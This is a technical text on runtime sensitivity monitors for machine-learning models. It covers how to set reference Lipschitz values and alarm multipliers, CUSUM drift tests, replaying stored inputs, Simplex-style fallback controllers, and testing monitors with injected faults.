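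Both values come from all the test inputs pooled together, so an alarm can miss a fault when a model is steep in one regime and flat in another. Suppose the example model controls a pump, and its sensitivity reaches 1.8 at full load but never exceeds 0.2 at idle. After a fault, the sensitivity at idle rises to 2.0. The ratio to the pooled maximum is only 1.1, so an alarm with κ = 2 does not fire. With a separate reference of 0.2 for idle, the ratio is 10 and the alarm fires.

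Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) keep values separate in this way in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, though to design controllers rather than to monitor a model. They estimate one Lipschitz constant for each input that the controller can apply to a physical system whose equations are unknown.

Using a separate reference value for each regime has a drawback, because each value is based on fewer inputs. If developers split the test set into ten regimes with 999 inputs each, a new input exceeds the maximum of its own regime about ten times as often as it would exceed the pooled maximum. The monitor also needs a label that identifies the regime of each input. A pump's load setting is a good label because it does not depend on the model. A classifier's predicted class is riskier, because a fault that changes the predicted class also changes the reference value, possibly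 to a higher one.

The reference can also be a certified upper bound on sensitivity over the whole range of permitted inputs. As long as the model is unchanged and the input is within that range, no lower-bound estimate can exceed the reference, apart from rounding error. Ordinary traffic therefore causes no false alarms even at κ = 1, and an alarm proves that the input is out of range or that the running model differs from the one the developers analysed. However, the monitor can miss faults. If the bound is 20 times the sensitivity at a typical input, a tenfold rise there goes unnoticed.

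| Reference | False alarms | Missed faults | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over test inputs | Few, but the rate varies a lot between test sets | More as the test set grows; one odd input can hide many | Large, clean test sets |
| High quantile | More at the same κ, at a steadier rate | Fewer at the same κ | Default choice for a single regime |
| One value per class or regime | More, because each value rests on fewer inputs | Fewest in flat regimes | Models with known, distinct regimes |
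| Certified bound over the input range | None from permitted inputs | Most, if the bound is loose | Detecting altered models or out-of-range inputs |

For most systems, a high quantile for each regime is probably the best starting point. If a regime has only a few dozen test inputs, its quantile is too unreliable to use, and the limit should come from a requirement on the output, as described below.

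### Why a sampled maximum falls short

A test set contains only some of the inputs the model can receive, so it can leave out those where the model is steepest. Suppose one in 100,000 live inputs falls in a steep region. The probability that none of the 9,999 test inputs falls in that region is (1 − 1/100,000)^9,999, or about 90%. At a million requests a day, about ten live inputs would fall in it.

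No statistical method can fully fix this without further assumptions. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that noisy simulation data cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant if some inputs remain unsampled, because the function may be arbitrarily steep between the sampled points. The data can give a lower confidence bound, which Keslin defines as the smallest λ for which some function with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ fits the measured averages to within a cutoff that allows for noise. The true function meets this cutoff with probability at least 1 − α, so the bound is at or below the true constant with at least that probability.

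If noise is negligible and the output is 0 at one point and 1 at a point 0.5 away, the Lipschitz constant is at least 2, but these two measurements don't rule out 200. Keslin proves that the lower bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows, and suggests choosing a large α to make the bound more likely to exceed the true constant. This may produce a useful estimate, but for a fixed number of points it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is high enough.

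### Extrapolating from the largest slopes

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, adds an assumption about how the largest values behave. We can then estimate the ceiling on those values from how the maxima of many samples cluster below it.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) used this method to plan robot motion in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*. They trained a network g to predict how a robot moves, and needed to bound its error away from the training points. Let f be the robot's true motion and L the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g. The error at a new point is at most L times the distance to the nearest training point, plus the error at that training point. In their one-dimensional example, L is 0.1919, no point is more than 0.3633 from a training point, and the largest training error is 0.1161, so the error is at most 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161 ≈ 0.186.

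To estimate L, they proceed as follows.

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of points, compute the slope for each pair (output difference divided by input distance), and keep the largest slope in the batch.
2. Repeat this for many batches to get a collection of maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. It says that a maximum falls below w with probability exp(−((γ − w)/a)ᵇ) for w < γ, and never exceeds γ. The numbers a and b set the width and shape of the curve. The location parameter γ is its ceiling, and the fitted γ is the estimate of L.
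4. Check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the fitted curve and the observed maxima. If the p-value is below 0.05, reject the fit and report failure.
5. Add a confidence margin, which is the standard error of γ times a factor set by the desired confidence. For 97.5% the factor is 1.96.

The reverse Weibull comes from a theorem that if the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape is Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Kazemi and colleagues argue that slopes must follow the reverse Weibull because it is the only one of the three with an upper bound, and the slopes of a Lipschitz function are also bounded. This is a good reason to try the reverse Weibull, but it doesn't prove that it fits, since the maxima of some bounded quantities follow the Gumbel shape. The test in step 4 is therefore worth keeping,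 though Kazemi and colleagues' own algorithm omits both the test and the margin.

Knuth and colleagues report these fits, all for simulated systems.

| System | Sample points | p-value | Fitted ceiling | Margin | Margin as share of ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-dimensional test system | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.6% |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.43 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 5.4% |
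| Robot arm, no obstacles | 275 | 0.58 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 1.1% |
| Robot arm, obstacles | 1,696 | 0.37 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 6.4% |

In every reported run of the planner with feedback control, the robot stayed within the predicted distance of its planned path. In the closest case, the error was 0.107 and the limit was 0.111. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the estimates of L, because the limit also includes the training error and could hold even if the estimates were somewhat too low.

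The margins look too small to rely on much. They account for uncertainty in fitting the curve, but not for the chance that every sample missed a separate steep patch. Knuth and colleagues also note that the stated confidence holds only as the batches become infinitely large, whereas 275 points form just 137 pairs if no point appears twice. A high p-value is weak support for the curve too, because their algorithm tests the curve on the same maxima it was fitted to, which makes ordinary p-values too high.

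They had good reason to sample anyway. The true motion f is unknown, so nobody can certify a bound on f − g. A certified bound is possible in principle for the learned network alone, but the tight method of Fazlyab and colleagues did not scale to their networks, several of which had a hidden layer of 4,000 units.

A monitor's designer has to adapt step 1, because the slope between two distant points is an average that can hide local steepness. In the one-dimensional model whose slope is 1 up to x = 1 and 8 beyond it, the pair 0 and 1.1 gives a slope of 1.8/1.1 ≈ 1.6, while the pair 1.02 and 1.08 gives 8. Kazemi and colleagues draw only pairs within a chosen distance of each other. For a monitor, that distance should be close to the radius r.

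Developers can also apply the method to the sensitivity estimates themselves, for example by splitting 10,000 of them into 100 batches and fitting the curve to the 100 maxima. This works poorly for values like those in the pump example. If the tail falls as the fourth power, the maxima follow the Fréchet family, which has no ceiling, and the fit will either fail the test or return a ceiling far above the data. A trained network with a finite Lipschitz constant has a ceiling, but it may be well above any estimate from 10,000 inputs. In that case, a high quantile is a safer reference.

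The method still appears in work on safe exploration, where a learning system has to try actions without ever entering a dangerous state. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe it as one way to estimate the Lipschitz constant of the environment. In their experiments, however, they set the constant by hand, which let them measure the effect of overestimating it. For a simple system with a true constant of 1.73, their algorithm found all the safe states and actions when it used 1.73 or 1.90. At 2.00, only 16% above the true value, it found about 1% of them.

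Yang and colleagues recommend starting from an overestimate and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, but never going below the true value. However, their procedure doesn't show when the value has become too low. Overestimates are much less of a problem for an alarm. A reference that is 16% too high raises the limit by 16%, which makes the monitor somewhat less sensitive but does not disable it.

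### The dispute over the CLEVER score

The best-known use of this method on neural networks drew an objection that also applies to monitors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) introduced CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for Network Robustness), a score that estimates how far an input must move before a classifier changes its answer. Weng and colleagues sample batches of points in a ball around the input, calculate the length of the margin's gradient at each point, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest value from each batch. The score is the margin divided by the fitted distribution's upper limit, capped at the radius of the ball. If the margin is 10 and the upper limit is 50, the classifier should keep its answer for any change shorter than 0.2.

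Goodfellow (2018) replied in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. Under gradient masking, a model's gradients are small or uninformative even though small input changes can alter its answer. In the simplest case, the margin is a staircase that falls from 1 to −1 in tiny flat steps over a distance of 0.2. The gradient is zero at every point sampled from a step, so the estimated ceiling is zero and the score takes its largest possible value, even though moving the input by slightly more than 0.1 changes the answer.

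The theory behind CLEVER assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't cover a staircase function with vertical steps. The practical problem remains when the steps are merely very steep, because the function is then Lipschitz continuous but sampling can still miss the steep parts. If those parts fill one millionth of the ball, there is about a 95% chance that 50,000 random points all miss them. Rounding inputs or using low-precision arithmetic creates small staircases of this kind in real systems.

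Later in 2018, Weng and colleagues extended the score to a wider range of models in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. For models that process their inputs with a step that has no useful gradient, they replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They also added a version of the score based on second derivatives, for classifiers smooth enough to have them. The extended score remains an estimate. In separate work that year, Weng and colleagues computed certified bounds for ReLU networks, which do answer Goodfellow's objection but are loose.

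Underestimating the local Lipschitz constant makes a CLEVER score dangerous because the classifier looks more robust than it is. In a monitor, the effect depends on which estimate is too low. An underestimate of L_ref lowers the limit and causes extra alarms, which is a nuisance but errs on the side of caution. The dangerous error is an underestimate at the live input, because the ratio then looks normal where the model is steep.

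### Choosing κ from an acceptable alarm rate

One way to choose κ is to start from the number of false alarms the operator can handle. This assumes that live and test inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, each of the 9,999 test values and the one new live value is equally likely to be the largest, so the live value exceeds the test maximum with probability 1/10,000. At κ = 1, a system that handles a million requests a day would then raise about 100 false alarms a day.

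Raising κ reduces that number at a rate that depends on the tail. If the share of inputs above a sensitivity s falls as 1/s⁴, doubling the limit divides the number of alarms by 2⁴ = 16. At κ = 2, about 6 alarms a day remain. Reducing them to one a day requires κ = 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2.

Two quantiles give a rough value for the exponent. In the example, one input in a hundred has a sensitivity above 0.57, and one in a thousand has a sensitivity above 1.01, which is 1.77 times as high. The exponent is therefore log 10 / log 1.77 ≈ 4. The number of alarms depends strongly on the exponent. At κ = 2, an exponent of 2 would leave 25 alarms a day, and an exponent of 6 would leave fewer than 2.

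The figure of 100 alarms a day is an average over all the test sets that the developers might have drawn. The maximum of any one test set may be unusually high or low, so the true rate at κ = 1 has a 10% chance of being above 230 alarms a day and a 10% chance of being below 11. The exceedance rate of the 99.9% quantile varies much less between test sets. It is typically within about a third of the expected 1,000 a day, which makes the quantile a better base for extrapolation.

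The extrapolation remains uncertain. At κ = 2 the limit is 3.6, and if the tail estimate is right, one input in 160,000 exceeds it. A test set of 9,999 inputs is too small to measure such a low rate directly. Logging sensitivity on live traffic for a few days, before anyone acts on the alarms, gives a direct count of the inputs that exceed the limit.

Drift, which the monitor is partly meant to detect, breaks the assumption of exchangeability, so the calculation predicts the alarm rate only while conditions match the test set. It also does not predict how alarms will cluster. A camera filming one difficult scene may trigger dozens of alarms within seconds, which is a reason to judge alarms over time windows.

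### Choosing κ from a requirement

A second way to choose κ is to start from the largest output change that the surrounding system can tolerate, because the alarm rate does not measure harm. Suppose that a sensor reading can be off by up to 0.02 and that the output must not change by more than 0.1 as a result. The sensitivity within 0.02 of the input can then be at most 0.1/0.02 = 5. With L_ref = 1.8, κ can be at most 5/1.8 ≈ 2.8.

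In this calculation, the limit κ · L_ref is always 5, so a different choice of L_ref changes only κ. We can therefore derive a limit from a requirement even in a regime with hardly any test data.

A limit of 5 refers to true sensitivity, so it matters whether the live estimator recovers the full value. The estimator's bias does not cancel here as it largely does in the ratio. If the estimator may return as little as half of the true value, a true sensitivity of 5 can show up as 2.5. The limit then has to come down to 2.5, and κ may not exceed 2.5/1.8 ≈ 1.4. Random probes make the difference even larger. For a model with 100 inputs and one output, their root-mean-square response is a tenth of the slope, so the reference drops from 1.8 to 0.18. Dividing 5 by 0.18 would give a κ of 28, which is far too large, so the designer has to scale the limit down to 0.5 as well.

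### When the two values conflict

In the example, the two methods agree reasonably well. An operator who can review six alarms a day needs κ of at least 2, and the requirement allows up to 2.8. A value near 2 is better because it puts the limit at 3.6, so the monitor still catches a true sensitivity of 5 if the live estimator recovers only 72% of it.

If the output is allowed to change by only 0.06, the sensitivity must stay below 3, so κ may not exceed 1.67 and the expected number of alarms rises to 13 a day. Raising κ to 2 to reduce the reviewers' workload would let through inputs where a sensor error can change the output by more than 0.06. This limit should therefore take priority, and the operator has to find another way to reduce the number of alarms or the work of reviewing each one.

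Reducing the input error is often the easiest option. If the sensor errors are random and independent, averaging two readings cuts their typical size from 0.02 to about 0.014. This raises the permitted sensitivity to about 4.2 and κ to about 2.4, which leaves roughly three alarms a day. An automatic response, such as taking another reading before anyone looks at the case, also makes a higher alarm rate easier to handle. Retraining the model for smoothness is slower but reduces the sensitivity itself.

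Sometimes the requirement gives a multiplier below 1. If the output may change by only 0.03, the sensitivity must stay below 1.5, but it already exceeds that for at least one test input. No choice of κ solves this, so the developers have to change the model, the sensor or the permitted range of inputs before release.

Two limits make sense for a model that has both steep and flat regimes. An absolute limit, taken from the requirement, triggers a protective response such as switching to a backup. A lower, relative limit for each regime triggers an investigation. In the pump example, a rise from 0.2 to 2.0 at idle is well below the absolute limit of 5 but is a strong sign that something has changed.

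Neither method makes κ a guarantee when L_ref and the live value are lower estimates. A ratio below κ is then inconclusive, and a ratio above κ does not prove that the model is steeper at that input than anywhere in the tested range. For example, the patch that covers one input in 100,000 may lie inside that range and have a slope of 8 that no test input revealed. An input there gives a ratio of 4.4 and rightly triggers an alarm, although the model has not changed since testing. Choosing κ therefore means guessing how much the tests missed, how much the live estimator misses and how many alarms are manageable.

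### What standards ask about stability

Developers who follow safety standards still have to make this judgement themselves. The most detailed material comes from aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out objectives for machine-learning systems in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02. Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one.

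Under objective LM-12, the applicant should verify that the trained model is stable across its whole operational design domain, the set of conditions it is meant to handle. Tests have to cover the input fluctuations expected in operation, such as sensor noise, for ordinary cases, singular points, and edge and corner cases. This is close to measuring local sensitivity at many test inputs. LM-13 adds robustness to adverse conditions (such as snow or fog), inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs. The guidance describes mathematical proof methods as promising for this objective but limited, for now, to local evaluations. LM-11 instead covers whether training gives similar results when the training data change slightly.

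Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat the stability and robustness checks for the inference model, the version converted to run on the target hardware. Conversion can change the arithmetic, and therefore the model's sensitivity, so developers should measure the reference L_ref on the converted model rather than the original trained model.

None of these objectives includes a safety multiplier or a numerical limit on sensitivity. They concern verification before release and do not require comparing live sensitivity with a reference. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

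EASA has since published a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it sets out a generic framework, which a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply to the individual fields of aviation. EASA says the first proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Neither summary mentions a sensitivity factor, though a short summary might well omit such a detail.

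The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers the use of formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to assess the robustness of neural networks. It distinguishes stability, whether the output stays the same as inputs vary over a given region, from sensitivity, how much the output varies. It appears to let users choose the region and the acceptable variation, and to prescribe no safety multiplier.

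A developer who wants a regulator to accept a sensitivity alarm has to justify the limit independently. The requirement-based value is easier to defend because the sensor error and the tolerated output change are usually already in the system's specification. The developer still needs the alarm-rate calculation to show that operators can keep up with the alarms.

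## Running the check, tracing an alarm and testing the monitor

After fixing L_ref and κ, the operator must decide which inputs to check and whether to delay the model's answer until the check finishes. An inline check delays the answer until the sensitivity estimate is ready, so the system can withhold an answer that a small input error might have changed. A deferred check runs later on logged inputs. It can't stop an individual answer, but it can reveal a lasting change in the model or its inputs.

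### Which inputs to check

An inline check must finish before the next input arrives. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, timed a monitor for a simulated emergency braking system. A neural network estimates the distance to the car ahead in about 4 milliseconds, and a new camera image arrives every 50 milliseconds. Because the network has a single output, a gradient check would take about 12 milliseconds, roughly the time of three model runs. For an equally fast network with many outputs, three rounds of power iteration would take about 60 milliseconds, which is too slow to check every image before the next one arrives.

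The same limit applies to Cai and Koutsoukos's own monitor. It measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, rather than local sensitivity, and reconstruction tends to be worse for unfamiliar images. Ten reconstructions per image took 37 milliseconds and twenty took 75. On their hardware, twenty reconstructions are too slow for the braking system, although they conclude that their method is fast enough for real-time use.

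For a system that handles a million requests a day, the number of model runs each estimator needs determines how much compute the main options use.

| Schedule | Extra model runs a day | Added computation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient of the margin at every request | 3,000,000 | 300% |
| Power iteration on a random 1% of requests | 150,000 | 15% |
| Search for a steep pair at 100 flagged inputs | 120,000 | 12% |
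| Power iteration on 1,000 stored test inputs, once a day | 15,000 | 1.5% |

Sampling makes detection slower. Suppose a fault pushes one input in 1,000 over the limit. Checking every request finds the first such input after about a minute and a half on average, while checking a 1% sample takes about two and a half hours. That delay may be acceptable for finding a lasting fault, but 99% of the fragile answers go out unchecked. Where a single bad answer can do serious harm, the inline check has to cover every request, even if only with an estimator that needs little compute.

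The sample should be random within each regime. A monitor that runs only when the servers are quiet mostly checks night-time traffic. If the model receives about a million requests a day, a 1% sample of all traffic gives only about 100 checks a day for a regime that supplies 1% of requests.

### Individual alarms and lasting changes

A single ratio above κ justifies rechecking that answer, but it is weak evidence that the system has changed. Cai and Koutsoukos warn that a test on single inputs can raise so many false alarms that it interferes with the system. In one of their simulated drives under normal conditions, the second network reconstructed a speed limit sign poorly, and the monitor's signal rose until the car had passed the sign.

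He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, handle brief disturbances by limiting how long or how often a violation may occur. Their monitor checks a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line of a runway. The network's outputs may leave their permitted range for less than two seconds, and another rule could allow at most three such episodes in 20 seconds. A sensitivity monitor can similarly raise an alarm only when the ratio stays above κ for several consecutive camera images, but it will then miss a region of high sensitivity that the system crosses quickly.

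A change in the model is often easier to detect from the median sensitivity than from the extremes. In the earlier example with L_ref = 1.8 and κ = 2, about 6 of a million daily inputs exceed the limit. If a fault doubles the sensitivity everywhere, that number rises to about 100, but a 1% sample would contain only about one alarm a day, which is easy to dismiss as chance. The median sensitivity of the sampled inputs also doubles, which is visible almost at once. If sensitivities typically lie within a factor of two of their median, the median of 100 inputs is accurate to about 9%.

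### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, detects a shift that is too small to stand out in any one measurement but persists. Let q_t be the median live sensitivity in hour t divided by the median in testing. The test starts with S₀ = 0 and updates a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + q_t − δ).

The monitor raises an alarm when the total S_t exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S_t to zero. The allowance δ is above the normal value of q, so S_t usually falls back to zero and climbs only if q stays above δ.

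Here is a run with δ = 1.5 and τ = 1.2, in which a fault doubles the sensitivity from hour 5 onward.

| Hour | q_t | q_t − δ | S_t |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 (alarm) |

The chance rise in hour 3 fades, while the fault triggers an alarm in its third hour. No hourly value reaches 2.5, so a fixed limit at that level would have missed the fault.

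Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only modestly. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), which applies change detection to radio interference, cites the classical result for tests that add up logarithms of likelihood ratios (how much more probable each observation is after the change than before it). At a threshold of h, the average time between false alarms is at least roughly eʰ observations, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to h. Raising h from 5 to 10 therefore increases the lower bound on that average from about 150 observations to about 22,000 and roughly doubles the delay.

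This result assumes that the designer knows both distributions, but the distribution of sensitivity after an unknown fault is rarely known. It also assumes independent observations, but successive camera images show nearly the same scene. Cai and Koutsoukos point out that such correlation can make their accumulated signal grow even on normal inputs. Replaying recorded normal traffic through the test is a more reliable way to choose τ for a sensitivity monitor.

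The CUSUM test can miss brief faults. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) examines classifiers that retrain themselves while running, so a lasting change in the data produces only a short burst of errors. A burst that exceeds the allowance by μ per observation for W observations adds about μW to the total, and the test misses it if μW is below the threshold. In the hourly example μ is 0.5, so a two-hour fault adds 1.0 and typically stays below the threshold of 1.2. Averaging over a long window can also miss a burst, because the normal observations dilute it. A monitor therefore needs both the single-input limit for short, large excursions and the CUSUM test for smaller, lasting ones.

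### Replaying the stored inputs

Neither test shows why sensitivity has risen. The model or its inputs may have changed. To distinguish these causes, the operator can run inputs from the original test through the live system again.

1. Before release, store about 1,000 test inputs in raw form, exactly as they arrive from the sensor or the user. Store the output and sensitivity for each, together with the estimator's settings and random directions.
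2. After an alarm, send these inputs through the complete live system and estimate their sensitivity again with the same settings.
3. Divide each new value by the old value for the same input, and take the median of these replay ratios.

If nothing in the system has changed, the replay ratio is 1.0 apart from rounding error, because the replay uses the same inputs and random directions. A ratio clearly above or below 1.0 means that the model or its pipeline has changed. If the ratio is 1.0 but live sensitivity is high, the likely cause is a change in the live inputs.

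Suppose a sensor reports x on a scale from 0 to 100. A preprocessing step divides by 100 to get z = x/100, and the model computes y = 100z. The output changes by 1 per unit of x at every input, so L_ref = 1. A software update then changes the preprocessing step to divide by 50. Now y = 2x, so a sensor error has twice as much effect on the output. The sensitivity ratio is 2.0 at every live input, which is too low to trigger an alarm with κ = 2.5. But when the operator replays the stored inputs, the ratio is also 2.0 instead of the expected value of about 1.0. Those inputs have not changed, so the fault must be in the system.

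A probe inserted after preprocessing misses this fault. By the chain rule,

dy/dx = dy/dz · dz/dx,

which was 100 × 1/100 = 1 before the update and is 100 × 1/50 = 2 after it. Altering z and watching y measures only dy/dz, which is 100 both times, so the ratio stays at 1.0 even on replay. With a curved model, such a probe might notice the fault indirectly, because a reading of 40 now enters the model as 0.8 instead of 0.4 and the slope may differ there. The replay ratio from raw inputs would then also vary around 2.0 instead of equalling it.

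Gradient-based estimators often miss sensitivity in the preprocessing too, because differentiating the network doesn't automatically differentiate the preprocessing code in front of it. The simplest remedy is to use random probes on the raw inputs during replay, even if the live check uses gradients. If preprocessing rounds its inputs, the probes have to be longer than the rounding step.

Comparing stored outputs is an even simpler way to detect this fault. A reading of 40 used to produce 40 and now produces 80, and the check takes one model run per input. Operators should therefore compare outputs first. The sensitivity comparison becomes useful when outputs are supposed to change, as after retraining, or when they have hardly changed. For example, adding a ripple of 0.05 · sin(100x) to the function f(x) = x changes no output by more than 0.05 but raises the slope to as much as 6.

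Replay only tests the system at the stored inputs. If an update made the model steeper in a region that none of them covers, the replay ratio would still be 1.0. To check for this, the operator can run recent live inputs through an archived copy of the released system, including its preprocessing. If the archived copy is flatter than the current system at those inputs, the update made the system steeper there, but if it is just as steep, the steepness was already present at release.

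Some software faults also look like changes in the inputs. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) lists upstream pipelines among the things that can shift a model's inputs. If a supplier's program starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, replay won't detect the fault, because the stored inputs bypass that program. A replay ratio of 1.0 therefore rules out faults only in the part of the system after the storage point.

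Both causes can be present at once. If live sensitivity has tripled and the replay ratio is 2.0, the system accounts for a factor of about 2 and the inputs for the remaining factor of 1.5, assuming the fault affects old and new inputs alike. A daily replay adds only about 1.5% to the computation in the example above, so it makes sense to run one every day and after each software update without waiting for an alarm.

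### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response to an alarm is to log the input, the estimate, and the versions of the model and preprocessing code. Logging is enough while the operator is still learning how often the alarm fires. If replay shows that an update caused the rise in the estimate, the natural next step is to restore the previous version.

When the system has to use the answer anyway, it can attach a wider margin of error, equal to the local sensitivity times the largest sensor error (±0.4 at an input of 1.3 in the earlier one-dimensional example). The margin is guaranteed only if the sensitivity value is an upper bound over the whole range of possible errors, and it doesn't cover the model's own mistakes.

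Referring the case to a person suits decisions that can wait, such as a loan application or a medical scan. A vehicle or an aircraft usually needs an automatic response. He et al. describe fallbacks ranging from dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers have designed such handovers under the name run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turning F-16. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

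A safe design has to hand control to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no backup controller can save. A sensitivity ratio doesn't measure whether there is still time to switch, so it can be an additional reason to switch but not the only one.

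The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module passes control from a high-performance but unverified controller to a simpler backup that engineers have proved safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still treats it as central to run-time assurance, and notes that the backup doesn't have to do everything the main controller does. Proving the backup safe in advance can be difficult, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof.

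In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues adapted the design to neural controllers. Before each action, the decision module predicts the next state and checks that the backup could still keep the system safe from there. In their simulated rover, the backup brakes to a stop. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its maximum braking is 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop. The safety distance adds 0.2 metres and the allowance for gaps between the sensors adds 0.01 metres, so the backup has to take over before an obstacle comes within 0.41 metres of a rover at full speed.

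Control returns to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps, and it keeps control from switching back and forth between the network and the backup. A sensitivity alarm needs a similar gap between its thresholds. For example, it could switch to the backup when the ratio exceeds κ = 2 and allow a return only after the ratio has stayed below 1.5 for some time.

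Adding a sensitivity alarm to this design does not weaken its safety guarantee. The decision module keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover, so the backup can take over at any time. An unnecessary alarm reduces performance, because the backup is slower or more cautious. However, the guarantee assumes an accurate model of the rover and full knowledge of its state. A sensor error that causes the neural network to make a mistake may also make the switching check wrong.

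The design also retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps generating actions for the current state without carrying them out, and a simulation shows where each would have led. The rover switched to its backup in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the initial and retrained networks without the backup on the same 1,000 starting positions. Runs with an action that would have triggered the switch fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

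Their simulated artificial pancreas is a harder case because the controller can't take back insulin it has already delivered, and the backup can only turn off the pump. With a deliberately undertrained network, 250 of the first 400 runs led to a switch, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. These are good results for switching and retraining, but they come only from simulation and include no sensitivity measurement. Running the idle network alongside the backup lets a sensitivity monitor keep measuring the network. But retraining changes the model, so developers have to measure L_ref again before the network returns to service.

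In NASA's runway-tracking system, a monitor can choose between several networks. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends the earlier work with Yu. A camera on the wing films the runway, a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and a simple controller steers. Before release, the analysis tool SYSAI simulates many drives of about three minutes each and maps the conditions under which the system fails. A run-time monitor called R2U2 then checks rules whose limits mostly come from that map.

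One analysis placed a dark patch in the camera image to imitate dirt on the lens. In most positions the patch did little harm, but in a few it made the better of two networks fail. The second network performed worse overall but was less affected by dirt. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of the critical positions, and to a verified fallback when neither network meets the requirements. A gradual handover avoids sudden steering movements, and a rule limits how often the system may switch.

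None of the rules measures local sensitivity. The closest one limits how fast the network's outputs may change over time. A steep network breaks this rule when its inputs jitter, but a flat one can also break it when the camera image changes abruptly. Adding a sensitivity ratio as another signal would help tell these cases apart. He and Schumann present the architecture and the offline analysis but give no detection or false-alarm rate for the monitor, so it is unclear how well the rules work together.

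### Testing the monitor before relying on it

Developers can measure those rates by inserting faults into recorded traffic. They run the monitor on several days of normal traffic and adjust its thresholds to a false-alarm rate that operators can handle. They then copy the recording, insert faults at random times and note whether and when the monitor raises an alarm. The faults should vary in size, because a preprocessing error that multiplies the inputs by 1.25 is much harder to detect than one that multiplies them by 4. The smallest fault size that the monitor detects reliably is more informative than one overall detection rate.

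*KAISEN* (2026) uses a similar procedure, although its CUSUM test monitors a measure of fairness between patient groups in clinical risk models. In a small trial with six runs, the test detected the inserted drift in four runs at each of three thresholds. Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest eliminated false alarms but increased the average delay from 1.25 to 5.25 time windows. *KAISEN* warns that a threshold with no false alarms is not automatically the best choice, because a degraded model keeps scoring patients until the alarm.

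Average detection delays are misleadingly short if they exclude the faults the monitor missed. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM tests to text from language models, counts each miss as the longest possible delay. If 20 windows had remained after the start of each drift in the small *KAISEN* trial, counting misses this way would raise the average delay at the highest threshold from 5.25 to about 10 windows.

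Measuring a false-alarm rate takes long recordings. Cai and Koutsoukos report settings with no false alarms in 108 normal drives and no misses in 92 drives with heavy simulated rain, at an average delay of under a second. But the normal drive they describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 drives add up to about 13 minutes, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour. They also chose the settings by searching for a short delay, apparently on the same drives, which would make the results look better than they would on new drives.

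False alarms also increase with the number of tests. A monitor that checks ten regimes every hour runs 240 tests a day, and if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it raises an average of 2.4 false alarms a day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* warns that engineers who receive frequent alerts start to ignore or disable them. In its simulated 30-day cycles, a standard correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows, substantially reduced false alarms but often also reduced detection of real drift.

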